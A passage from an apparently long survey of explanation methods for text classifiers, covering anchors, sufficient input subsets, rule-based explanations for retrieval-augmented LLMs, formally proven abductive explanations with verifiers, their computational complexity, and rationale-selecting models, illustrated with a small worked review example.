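The faster search lengthened the average anchor from 4.3 to 5.4 words, because borrowed words do not always fit the new text and the search then has to add others. Coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. With another model, Gemma-2-2B, on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the time fell from 270 to 59 seconds and coverage from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues speed up the search but do not change the definition of precision, so the objection about new reviews applies to their rules too.

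If-then rules have also found a use with language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Such a system first searches a database and then passes the best matches to the model along with the question. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, look for sets of documents that guarantee a certain kind of answer. Let S be all the retrieved documents, q the question with its instructions, and O a test that the user writes, such as "the answer contradicts the clinical evidence", which returns 1 if the answer M(T, q) meets it. A subset R is a valid rule if

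$$O(M(T, q)) = 1 \quad \text{for every } T \text{ with } R \subseteq T \subseteq S$$

The answer must pass the test whenever the documents in R are present, regardless of which others are included. In the paper's example, a medical chatbot plays down a useful treatment for Long COVID. Of the five documents it retrieved, the second and fourth together always lead to the wrong answer, but neither always does so alone. Someone who maintains the database then knows to check those two documents.

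Unlike an anchor, this rule must hold in every case. Checking every case is feasible because there are few documents and the only alteration is to leave some out. Ten documents have only 1,024 combinations. The search starts with all the documents and works down to smaller sets. When a combination fails the test, the search skips its subsets, since none of them can be a valid rule. With ten documents, the search needed about 500 runs of the model on average, and Rorseth and colleagues regard ten as the practical limit. The rule covers only combinations of these documents, so an eleventh could still change the answer.

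They tested the method on GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 50 questions with five documents each, two of which were supposed to be necessary for the answer. The search found nearly all the expected rules, but also many with fewer documents than the question seemed to require. Sometimes another document happened to contain the missing fact. In other cases the models ignored the instruction to rely on the documents and guessed, often correctly, probably because they had seen the same Wikipedia articles in training. One document could then be enough for an answer that came partly from the model's memory.

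## The view that the words should suffice when the rest of the review is hidden

Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors to help people predict what a model will do with new texts. Carter and colleagues aim only to find words in one review that are enough for the model's decision, meaning that they bring the score up to the threshold when the rest of the review is blanked out. Their explanations don't summarise the model's computation, which may be too complex for a short summary to be accurate.

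The claim that a set of words suffices can be checked by running the model once on the review with the other words masked. LIME's weights, by contrast, come from a simplified copy of the model, which can be wrong. Carter and colleagues therefore call their method fully faithful, meaning that its explanations accurately represent what the model does, whether or not they sound convincing. This is true for the masked review, but the model may not rely on the same words when it has the whole review.

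Other researchers had looked for a few words whose removal changes the decision. Carter and colleagues object that such words explain the decision only in combination with the rest of the review. In the four-word example, "superb" is necessary because "moving" cannot outweigh the two complaints. If the reviewer had also written "wonderful", with a weight of 2.0, the review would stay positive without "superb" (the total would be 1.1), though "superb" would still suffice alone.

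### Three criteria

A review can contain several separate pieces of evidence, so the method returns a collection of sets S₁ to S_K that do not overlap. Let x_S be the review with every word outside S masked. As before, f is the model's score and τ the threshold. Carter and colleagues want the collection to meet three criteria:

1. Each set suffices, so f(x_{S_k}) ≥ τ for every k.
2. None can be shortened, so no smaller set S′ inside S_k has f(x_{S′}) ≥ τ.
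3. What remains no longer supports the decision, so f(x_R) < τ, where R contains the words outside all the sets.

The third criterion makes the collection of sets necessary as a whole, even when no single set is necessary. The beer review with "phenomenal", vanilla and bourbon had three sets. Masking all three brings the aroma score below the threshold, but masking only the first does not, since the search would otherwise have ended there.

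### The search

The search starts with the full review. It masks each word in turn, runs the model on each version, and permanently removes the word whose loss leaves the highest score. It repeats this until no words are left. Then it puts words back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored words are the first set. The search then masks them in the original review and, if the rest still reaches the threshold, looks for another set there.

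Carter and colleagues start with the full text and remove words, because a search that starts with a blank text and adds words can miss pairs like "not" and "bad". Removing words lets them test each word while its partner is still in place.

The four-word review has 19 words in all, 15 of them neutral, and its label is positive if the total is above 0.

| Word removed | Total of the words left |
|---|---|
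| none | 1.6 |
| dull | 2.9 |
| thin | 3.7 |
| the neutral words, one at a time | 3.7 |
| moving | 2.5 |
| superb | 0 |

The total rises at first because the search masks the complaints before any other words. Carter and colleagues saw the same pattern in the beer reviews, where the score fell quickly only when the last few words were masked. In this example, the search puts "superb" back first, gets a total of 2.5, and returns {superb}. It then masks "superb" in the original review. The remaining words add up to −0.9, so the search stops.

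The procedure never reports {moving}, although "moving" also suffices alone. Carter and colleagues write that, for a weighted sum, every word that suffices alone will get its own set. Under their stopping rule, this is false when the remaining complaints outweigh the remaining praise. According to the documentation of seqgra, a software package that includes the procedure, the convention is deliberate, and a part of a text that reaches the threshold does not count if the whole text is below it. The third criterion therefore guarantees only that the remaining words together do not support the label, and some of them might still do so alone.

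Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, raise the related objection that words of praise will naturally suffice once the complaints are hidden, but real reviews contain both. They propose hiding only the other words of praise and keeping every complaint. In the example, "superb" passes this test with 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4, and "moving" fails with −0.9. If the weight of "superb" were 2.0, the review would still be positive and Carter and colleagues' search would still return {superb}. The stricter test would require both words, because "superb" alone would not outweigh the complaints. This test suits a reader who wants to know why the praise outweighed the complaints, while the original test identifies praise that is strong enough when the complaints are hidden.

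### What the search guarantees

It might seem wasteful to continue removing words once the score has dropped below the threshold. But the score can recover. Take "This show is never not funny" and a threshold of 0.8, and suppose a network gives these scores:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| never, not, funny | 0.90 |
| not, funny | 0.20 |
| never, funny | 0.10 |
| never, not | 0.15 |
| funny | 0.90 |

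With these three words left, the search removes "never", because that leaves the highest score, 0.20. It then removes "not", the score returns to 0.90, and the final set is {funny}. Stopping at the first failure, when the score was 0.20, would have returned all three words. Carter and colleagues show a real case in a network that recognises handwritten digits. For one image of a 9, stopping at the first failure would have produced a much larger set of pixels than the complete search did.

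They prove two propositions about the result. One is that removing any single word from a set brings the score below the threshold. This holds because the search always removes the word whose loss lowers the score least, and the set is the smallest one it reaches that still passes. Removing the next word brought the score below the threshold, so removing any other word would have too.

The second criterion is stricter, because the set must also stop being sufficient when several words are dropped at once. Suppose "never not" scores 0.50 instead of 0.15, as a text without an opinion could well do. The search then removes "funny" first, since that leaves the highest score, and later has to put back all three words to reach 0.8, although "funny" alone would have been enough. Carter and colleagues therefore say their sets meet the criteria only approximately.

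The other proposition is that the score falls below the threshold when all the sets are masked, unless they cover the entire review. This just restates the condition for stopping the search.

Guaranteeing the smallest set would take far more computation. Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that finding one is NP-complete even with a fixed blank, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. For a text of n words, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size, for any ε above 0. Practical methods therefore have to use shortcuts, such as removing one word at a time.

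Even the shortcut takes many runs of the model. The 19-word review needs 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 190 runs for its first set, and a review of 150 words needs 11,325. In general, finding k sets in a text of p words takes on the order of p²k runs. The runs within a round are independent, so a graphics processor can do them together, which reduces the waiting time to about pk steps. On Bassan and colleagues' BERT classifier, the search averaged 14.9 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 22.4 seconds for Anchors, and never reached the time limit.

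### Comparison with other methods on beer reviews

Carter and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each of three ratings (aroma, appearance and palate) on 70,000 to 80,000 beer reviews. On unseen reviews, the predicted aroma ratings correlated with the reviewers' own at 0.76. Sets for strong praise had to reach a threshold of 0.85.

They compared their search with three other ways of ranking words. LIME ranks them by the weights in its simplified copy of the model. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, starts from a blank input, moves gradually to the real one, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. The third masks one word at a time in the full review and measures the change in the score.

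When the other methods had to return as many words as the sufficient input subset for the same review, their words often left the score well below the 0.85 threshold. Carter and colleagues then let each method add words from its own ranking until the score reached the threshold. The table shows the resulting lengths as a percentage of the review.

| Ranking method | Aroma, median | Aroma, longest | Appearance, median | Palate, median |
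|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | 3.9 | 17.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Masking one word at a time | 5.1 | 18.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| LIME | 7.2 | 84.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7 | 89.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The search gave the shortest sets for all three ratings, as expected, since it is the only one of the four methods that looks for short sufficient sets. The set-up also put two of the others at a disadvantage. For integrated gradients, Carter and colleagues ranked words by the size of their effect and ignored its direction, so a strong complaint could enter a set meant to support praise. LIME deleted words, whereas the test replaced them with the average embedding. Masking one word at a time is the fairest comparison. It does worse because it measures each word only once, in the full review. If a reviewer praises the smell twice, masking either passage changes little, and both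 may rank too low. The search recalculates after every removal, so it registers the effect of the second passage once the first has gone.

### Phrases that recur across reviews

Each set explains one prediction, so to find out which words the network responds to in general, Carter and colleagues collected the sets from thousands of unseen reviews and grouped those that shared many words. For positive aroma predictions by the LSTM, one group contained sets such as {pineapple, grapefruit, pineapple, grapefruit} and {mango, pineapple, incredible}, another contained variations on "creme brulee", and a third contained general praise such as {smell, amazing, wonderful}. The groups for negative predictions included "awful", "skunky" and "vomit".

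One negative group was about rice, and its sets included {budweiser, rice}. Neither word describes a smell. The network had probably learned that reviewers give low aroma ratings to mass-market lagers, some of which are brewed with rice. This association may help on BeerAdvocate but fail elsewhere, and a reader who looks at explanations one at a time could easily miss it.

When all other words are masked, the model's score depends only on the kept words and their positions, so {awful} would suffice in nearly any review that contains "awful". The set's 15 occurrences therefore show how often reviewers used the word and the search selected it, but not that "awful" decides the prediction when the other words are visible.

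### Sentences that people marked

Carter and colleagues examined 422 networks that each predict whether a certain protein binds to a piece of DNA. Biologists already know the typical binding patterns, so each method's selections can be compared with something close to the right answer. The sufficient sets matched these patterns more closely than the other methods' selections did. This supports the method if, as Carter and colleagues assume, the networks predict well because they have learned the patterns.

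Sentiment has no such reference, so they turned to the beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. They took reviews with a high aroma rating and a high predicted score, masked everything except the aroma sentences, and measured how much the score changed:

$$\mathrm{QHS} = f(x_S) - f(x)$$

Here S contains the words in the marked sentences, and a value near 0 means that these sentences preserve the score. Results varied widely across the reviews. In one the difference was only 0.003, while in another the score fell by 0.304, from 0.928 to about 0.62, far below the threshold. Often the marked sentences were not enough to preserve the prediction. Where they did preserve the score, the sufficient input subsets were more likely to lie inside those sentences (correlation 0.49).

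Carter and colleagues conclude that the LSTM often bases its decisions on parts of the text that people would not consider appropriate, and that the worst cases may be signs of overfitting. The annotations are a weak basis for this conclusion, because a sentence can be about an aspect without justifying its rating. "The nose is mostly malt and honey" is about aroma but doesn't show how much the reviewer liked it. A network that also uses enthusiasm from elsewhere in the review may be making a sensible guess.

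Later research found similar mismatches with the words people marked as explanations. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested these annotations from six datasets, two of them with movie reviews, on four types of model. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, was the most accurate. But in five of the six datasets, the marked words preserved its predictions less well than they preserved those of simpler models, so a poor match does not reliably indicate a poor model.

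They trace failures to several causes. Annotators sometimes leave out a word that the task requires, and models sometimes fail to learn the expected rule. The measure itself can also mislead. It takes the drop in the label's probability when only the marked words remain, and subtracts it from 1. The four-word review has a probability of 0.83 of being positive and a blank text has 0.50, so keeping no words at all already scores 0.67. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling:

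$$\mathrm{NormSuff}(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Suff}(S) - \mathrm{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \mathrm{Suff}(\varnothing)}$$

The empty set now scores 0. Keeping only "moving" scores 0.81 instead of 0.94.

Newer models are no more consistent. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, compared BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo on six datasets, including snippets from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On average, BERT became less confident in the correct label when it received only the marked words, while ModernBERT became more confident. In one snippet, the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" had a higher probability of being positive than the whole text. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure mainly captures how the surrounding words affect the prediction and captures little about the quality of the marked words. Good scores also did not predict accuracy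 gains from training a model to attend to the marked words.

The beer result rules out using people's choices as an answer key for this LSTM. It doesn't show which words the LSTM used in the full reviews, because both the marked sentences and the sufficient sets were tested only with the rest of the text masked.

### Sets tested on another network

Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network to predict aroma. It applies 128 pattern detectors to three neighbouring words at a time and keeps each detector's strongest response from anywhere in the review. Its predictions were about as accurate as the LSTM's, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.76. When they gave each network the other's sufficient sets, the scores were typically below 0.85.

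When Carter and colleagues grouped the sets from both networks together, some groups came almost entirely from one network. "Delicious" and "very nice" were sufficient sets only for the convolutional network, while 70 percent of the sets in a group around "complex aroma" came from the LSTM. They infer that the convolutional network relies more on general praise and is worse at distinguishing praise for the smell from praise for the taste. If so, a developer would have a reason to prefer the LSTM when the two networks are equally accurate.

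The result also shows that the sets depend on the network as well as on the review. Other kinds of explanation carry over more easily from one model to another. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model predicted the answers of various language models. Reading Llama's written reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Much of that reasoning was evidently about the question rather than specific to Llama.

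It is less clear that the two networks use different evidence when they process complete reviews. The search stops adding words as soon as the score reaches 0.85, so many of the sets barely reach that threshold. A second network that responded to the same words slightly less strongly would score those sets below 0.85. The networks may also respond differently to a text that is almost entirely blank.

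Sets may fail to transfer even between networks of the same design. In an image experiment in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that one network classified small sets of pixels with 94.8 percent accuracy, while a second network of the same design reached only 25.8 percent on the same sets. Before attributing the beer result to the difference between an LSTM and a convolutional network, one would need to know how well sets transfer between two LSTMs trained from different random starting points.

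## The view that only proven sufficiency counts

A sufficient input subset has to keep the label in one test, where blanks replace all the other words, while an anchor has to keep it in most of a sample of random replacements. Researchers in formal explainable AI, who apply logic and automated proof to classifiers, argue that neither result proves the kept words are sufficient. If even one allowed replacement of the other words changes the label, the kept words are not sufficient, because the label also depends on words that the explanation leaves out.

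*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives a medical example. Suppose an explanation attributes a skin diagnosis to the patient's lesions alone, but the model gives a different diagnosis to patients with similar lesions and another skin tone. The explanation is wrong and hides a bias. Random tests could miss this if few of the sampled patients had that skin tone, but a proof has to cover all such patients.

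This view is hard to dispute as a claim about what "sufficient" means. But it is difficult to decide which replacements to allow, and then to prove anything about a network with thousands of neurons.

### Prime implicants and abductive explanations

The idea comes from logic, where an implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that makes the formula true whatever else holds. An implicant is prime if all its conditions are needed. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) used prime implicants to explain single decisions. In its main example, a classifier decides whether to admit a student from four yes-or-no facts: work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. For a student with all four, the decision has three prime implicants. Work experience and good grades are enough together, and so is either of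 them combined with a first application and a passed exam.

In this classifier a "yes" always raises the chance of admission, so the worst case is a "no" for every fact left out, and testing that case alone shows whether a set suffices. Most classifiers have no worst case that can be identified in advance. Shih and colleagues handle these by converting the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that gives the same answer as the classifier for every input, and extracting the prime implicants from it. They did this for a classifier that predicts a US Congress member's party from 16 votes. One Republican's record had 30 prime implicants, the shortest with nine votes. They describe an anchor as a probabilistic version of a prime implicant, since a prime implicant has a precision of 100 percent by definition.

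A decision diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features, so this approach does not suit neural networks that process text. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, instead wrote the network itself as a list of constraints and gave them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. Let C be the facts about the input, F the constraints that describe the network and E its prediction. A subset C′ of the facts is an abductive explanation if it is minimal and

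$$C' \wedge F \models E$$

which means that the prediction follows from the kept facts and the network alone. To check this, the solver looks for an input that agrees with C′ but gets a different prediction. If it proves that none exists, C′ suffices.

The constraints are simple because of how these networks work. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With inputs x, weights a, a constant b and output y, this becomes

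$$\sum_j a_j x_j + b = y - s, \qquad y \geq 0, \quad s \geq 0$$

plus a switch that forces either y or s to be 0. Everything except the switches is ordinary linear arithmetic. But each neuron adds a switch, and 20 neurons already have about a million combinations of settings. The solver tries to rule out most of them without checking each one.

Ignatiev and colleagues find a minimal set by starting with all the features and trying to drop each one in turn, keeping it only if the solver finds an input that changes the prediction. One pass is enough because keeping another word only reduces the number of possible replacements, so a sufficient set stays sufficient. This isn't guaranteed when dropped words are replaced with blanks.

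The sets they proved sufficient were large. On 12 small tables of data, with networks of 10 to 20 hidden neurons, the minimal sets contained 60.5 percent of the features on average. For images of handwritten digits, they contained 64 percent of the 784 pixels and took 53 seconds each to find, and the search for a smallest set never finished within an hour. The result also depended on the order in which the search tested the pixels. When it began at the top left, it kept mostly pixels from the bottom of the image. Ignatiev and colleagues call this result logically correct but concede that it gives users no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit.

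### Limiting the replacements to similar words

Unlimited replacement is even less useful for reviews. The total in the four-word example is 1.6. If the vocabulary contains a word with a weight of −3, putting it in place of any single word makes the label negative. Even replacing "dull" with it lowers the total by 1.7, to −0.1. No word can then be left out, so the only sufficient set is the whole review, including "a" and "and".

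In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), who brought abductive explanations to sentiment, point out that embeddings make this worse. A solver that can assign any numbers to a missing word can use values far more extreme than those of any real word. Limiting how far each embedding can move does not always help. With a limit of only 0.1, the smallest proven set for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was already the whole text.

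La Malfa and colleagues therefore tie the limit to actual words. For each word, they take the k words with the nearest embeddings and draw the smallest box that contains them all. In two dimensions, this is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. A set of words is a robust explanation if keeping those words fixed guarantees the same label wherever the other words move within their boxes. The user assigns each word a cost, and the goal is to find the robust explanation with the lowest total cost. If all the costs are equal, this is the smallest set.

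A box is convenient for proofs because each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit, but it also contains points that match no word. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the classifier adds them to get the word's weight. "Moving" is at (0.6, 0.6), so its weight is 1.2. Its neighbours are "touching" at (0.9, 0.4) and "slow" at (−0.2, 0.9), with weights of 1.3 and 0.7. The box runs from −0.2 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the second. The proof has to cover its lowest corner, (−0.2, 0.4), where the weight is 0.2, well below that of any of the three words.

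### Finding the smallest proven set

The table gives such a limit for each opinion word in the example. The neutral words have only neutral neighbours.

| Word | Weight | Lowest weight in its box | Possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +2.5 | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| moving | +1.2 | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| thin | −0.8 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| dull | −1.3 | −1.6 | 0.3 |

The label changes if the falls of the omitted words add up to 1.6 or more. A search that drops words one at a time, starting with "superb", can drop that word because the total score stays at 0.1. It must then keep the other three, so it returns {moving, thin, dull}. This set is proven sufficient and minimal, yet it contains both criticisms and omits the strongest word of praise. If the search tries the words in the opposite order, it returns {superb, moving}.

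La Malfa and colleagues adapted two methods to find a smallest set reliably. Both rely on a verifier, a program that either proves that the label holds throughout the boxes or returns a counterexample, a point where the label changes. A verifier computes limits on each neuron's output and, if these are too loose to give an answer, splits the problem into cases by whether a neuron is on or off. La Malfa and colleagues used existing verifiers, Marabou for fully connected networks and Neurify for convolutional ones.

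The first method, which Ignatiev and colleagues had used for tables, uses counterexamples. If changing "superb" and "moving" is enough to flip the label, every sufficient set must contain at least one of these words. The search collects such groups of words and always tests the smallest set that contains a word from each group, known as a hitting set.

| Round | Words kept | Words changed in the counterexample | Total |
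|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | superb, moving | −0.9 |
| 2 | superb | moving, thin | −0.1 |
| 3 | moving | superb, dull | −0.2 |
| 4 | superb, moving | no counterexample exists | 0.6 at worst |

After the third round, no single word occurs in all three groups, so a sufficient set needs at least two words. The fourth round proves that two are enough.

Counterexamples that change few words are the most useful, because an explanation must include at least one of the changed words, and a small group leaves fewer choices. A verifier may return a counterexample that changes nearly every word, which rules out very few explanations. La Malfa and colleagues added a fast random search for label changes that involve only a few words. The search can't prove that an explanation is sufficient, but it finds many small groups between calls to the verifier.

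The second method looks for the largest set of words that can all vary together without changing the label. The remaining words form a smallest sufficient set. The search frees words one at a time, checks each addition with the verifier, and then backtracks to try alternatives. It abandons a branch when freeing all the remaining words in it would still not beat the largest set found so far. In the example, "thin" and "dull" can vary together, but no three of the opinion words can.

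Which method was faster depended on the text. On "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", the first method took 10.5 seconds, or 115 without the random search, and the second took 0.4. On a short tweet, the first took 159 seconds and the second took 931. Without the random search, the first was still running on the tweet after two hours.

### Sets that fix a label and sets that can flip it

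The hitting-set method works because a set of words is sufficient exactly when it shares a word with every flipping set. A set of words is a flipping set if changing only those words can change the label. In the example, the minimal flipping sets are {superb, moving}, {superb, thin}, {superb, dull} and {moving, thin}, and the minimal sufficient sets are {superb, moving}, {superb, thin} and {moving, thin, dull}. If a set shared no word with some flipping set, all the words in that flipping set would be free to vary, and the label could change. A set that shares a word with every flipping set leaves none of them completely free, so it suffices. Either collection of minimal sets can therefore be worked out from the other.

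This also connects sufficient and necessary words. If changing one word alone can flip the label, that word belongs to every sufficient set. The example has no such word, so it has several sufficient sets, and no word occurs in all of them.

With a flipping set, we know only that some change to its words alters the label. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a stronger kind of explanation that guarantees the new label. Their example has the same form as the earlier classifier that outputs "positive" for a text with both "not" and "bad", or with "good". A text with only "not" is negative, and the minimal sufficient reason is that "bad" and "good" are both absent. Adding either word would flip the label, but "good" guarantees a positive label whatever other words change, while "bad" does so only as long as "not" stays. This guarantee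 is more useful than a list of the words that could matter to a reader who wants to know how a text could get a different label.

### Tests on short reviews and tweets

La Malfa and colleagues tested their methods on 40 texts each from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, IMDB and a collection of tweets. The texts had at most 100 words, and some were difficult because they contained negation or mixed opinions. The networks had three to six layers and at most 20,000 parameters (learned numbers). Each embedding had only five numbers, which kept the proofs manageable. On IMDB, the networks were right 69 to 81 percent of the time, less often than the bag-of-words classifiers of 2011, which could use the whole review.

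Most of the sets La Malfa and colleagues show are short and fit the predicted sentiment, but some include neutral words such as "film" and "and". They attribute these words to weaknesses in the classifier, since they were more common with less accurate networks. The worst-case rule may also be a cause. A neutral word may have to stay in the set because replacing it could change the label, even if the word itself contributes nothing to that label.

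La Malfa and colleagues describe a fully connected network that wrongly labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative. The proven set contains the strongly negative words, and the researchers conclude that the network treats "not" as a sign of a negative review instead of as reversing "dreadful". This diagnosis is plausible, and a developer could test it on similar sentences, but the proof shows only that these words keep the label negative when the others change slightly. A convolutional network in the same study labelled the sentence correctly.

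They also used proofs to detect bias. In their definition, a decision is biased if it depends on words that should not matter, such as people's names. The test keeps all the other words fixed and lets only the names vary. If the verifier finds that this can change the label, every proven set must include at least one name, because a set without names would also let them vary and allow the same change. A network that used only the first ten words of a text failed this test on a review of *Austin Powers in Goldmember* and on one that begins with Salma Hayek's work on *Frida*.

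However, the replacement for a name can be a word that isn't a name. For the *Frida* review, the boxes covered each word's 375 nearest neighbours, which may well include words of praise and criticism. If the label changes when "tedious" replaces "Salma", this does not show that the network has learned anything about Salma Hayek. Allowing only other names as replacements would make a fairer test.

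### Anchors in the worst case

Verifiers can also check explanations from other methods. La Malfa and colleagues computed anchors for fully connected and convolutional networks, then tested whether the label stayed the same throughout the boxes around the words outside each anchor. The boxes covered 15 neighbours per word for the fully connected networks and 25 for the convolutional ones.

| Network | Texts | Average precision of anchors | Anchors proven robust |
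|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

If the percentages are out of all 40 texts, 12.5 percent is five anchors and 7.5 percent is three, so the differences between the rows mean little. The test was also harder for the convolutional networks, because their boxes were larger. But it is striking that almost none of the anchors passed, even though almost all of them had a precision near 1.

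The two figures are consistent because an anchor may have exceptions, whereas a single exception makes a proof fail. If 0.4 percent of a million possible replacements change the label, precision is 0.996 and there are 4,000 exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues never promised that an anchor would have no exceptions, and La Malfa and colleagues themselves remark that anchors are not designed to guarantee this.

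La Malfa and colleagues had nevertheless expected anchors to do fairly well, because the boxes are small compared with the range of words that the anchor method samples. But the boxes also contain points that match no word, which this comparison overlooks. In the four-word example, {superb} fails the box test because the other three words can lower the total by 2.0. Half of the fall for "moving" comes from the empty corner of its box. If only real words could replace "moving", and the limits for "thin" and "dull" also came from real words, the three could lower the total by only 1.5, and {superb} would pass. The published percentages do not separate failures with real words from failures at empty points, so they show that anchors lack the formal guarantee, but not how often an ordinary change of wording would make an anchor fail.

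La Malfa and colleagues also offer a way to repair an anchor that isn't provably sufficient. Their search keeps the anchor's words and adds the fewest others needed for the verifier to prove the set sufficient. For {superb}, adding either "moving" or "thin" is enough. A reader may find the extended anchor easier to understand than a proven set computed from scratch.

### The cost of a guarantee

Results similar to Bassan and colleagues' 2025 result for a fixed blank exist for the other two replacement rules. The table compares all three for ReLU networks, where n is the number of words and ε is any number above 0.

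| Replacement rule | Finding a smallest set | Guaranteeing a set close to the smallest size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed blank | NP-complete | NP-hard within a factor of n^(1−ε) |
| Random words | NP^PP-hard | NP-hard within a factor of n^(1−ε) |
| Worst case | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) |

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. If a fixed blank replaces every word outside a proposed set, you can check the set by running the model once, but there may be an enormous number of sets to choose from.

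Under the other rules, even checking a set is difficult. With random words, an exact check has to count how many of the possible replacements keep the label. The class NP^PP covers problems like this, which require searching for a solution and counting to confirm it. The worst-case rule requires showing that no replacement changes the label, which for a neural network is already hard for a single set. The class Σ₂ᵖ covers the problem of finding a set for which no counterexample exists. Computer scientists widely believe that both classes contain problems much harder than those in NP.

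Accepting a somewhat longer set does not avoid the problem. For blanks and random words, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a set within a factor close to n of the smallest, where n is the number of words in the review. Such a guarantee would be almost worthless, since the whole review is at most n times as long as the smallest non-empty set. For the worst case, the guarantee is NP-hard up to a factor of about the square root of n, or roughly ten for a text of 100 words. These results concern the hardest networks and texts as n grows. They do not rule out a fast search for a particular network, and they do not apply to methods that settle for a minimal set.

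Sufficiency can be much easier to prove for simpler models. For decision trees, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) show in *EXPLAINER* that the number of solver calls grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. For neural additive models, Bassan and colleagues' 2026 method first ranks the features. The number of proofs needed after that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so doubling the features adds about one proof.

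Those additive models share the weakness of the four-word classifier, since a sum of separate scores cannot represent "not bad". In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied additive models that also contain terms combining a few features. Finding a smallest sufficient set for these models is as hard as for general networks, even when the number of features per term is capped. They found efficient methods for models whose terms overlap little, and for a stricter test of sufficiency in which a word that occurs in two terms may be replaced differently in each. No real text could contain both replacements at once, so the test sometimes rejects a sufficient set, but every set it accepts is sufficient.

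### Proofs for larger networks

In most later work, researchers looked for a minimal set instead of the smallest one. Wu and colleagues extended the approach to images in 2022. Their system tries to drop the pixels one by one, starting with those that seem to affect the output least. For each pixel it keeps, it also returns a counterexample, a similar image with a different label.

With larger networks, verifiers often run out of time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that when this happened on a feature, earlier methods kept it in the explanation, although it might not matter. For one handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, the resulting explanation covered much of the image. De Palma and colleagues sort features into three groups: those that the verifier has proved can vary, those for which it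 found a counterexample, and those it could not settle. For the same digit, the features with counterexamples covered only a small area and pointed to a recognisable change into another digit. With a review, readers could then tell whether a word is in the set because changing it can flip the label or only because the proof failed.

Another way to save time is to settle for looser limits. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, replace the network with a weighted sum whose worst case is always at least as bad as the network's. They then add up the possible falls, much as in the four-word example, and free many pixels at once. For a network that recognises traffic signs, this took 7.4 seconds per image, compared with 185 for the best earlier method, and the sets were slightly smaller on average. They also applied the method to a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. The sets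 are still proven sufficient, but they may contain pixels that a more exact method could have dropped.

These experiments used images, and De Palma and colleagues also used tables. None of these methods has produced proven word sets for a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models. BERT has over 100 million parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest network in the sentiment experiments. It also multiplies together values that depend on the input, which the linear constraints described above cannot express exactly. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves claims only about small parts extracted from transformers and for a limited set of inputs, and its stated goal is not to verify arbitrary language models. Bassan and colleagues have trained language classifiers to output sufficient words along with the label, but the training encourages sufficiency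 without proving it.

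## The view that the model should name its own sufficient words

All the methods so far explain a classifier that has already been trained. They find sufficient words by running the model on altered reviews, which is slow and relies on the model's output for texts unlike its training data, such as a review with most of its words masked. Some researchers propose to solve both problems during training. If the model outputs sufficient words together with the label, no search is needed afterwards. And if the training data includes reviews with most of their words missing, such reviews are no longer unusual inputs.

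### A selector and a predictor

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) split the classifier into two networks. The selector receives the whole review and keeps or drops each word. The predictor receives only the kept words and outputs the rating. Lei and colleagues call the kept words a rationale, a general term for the part of a text that someone offers as the reason for a label.

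Nobody tells the selector which words to keep. Instead, both networks learn to reduce a single cost. Let y be the reviewer's rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and ỹ the predictor's output, and let z_t be 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it doesn't. For one rating, the cost is

$$(\tilde{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

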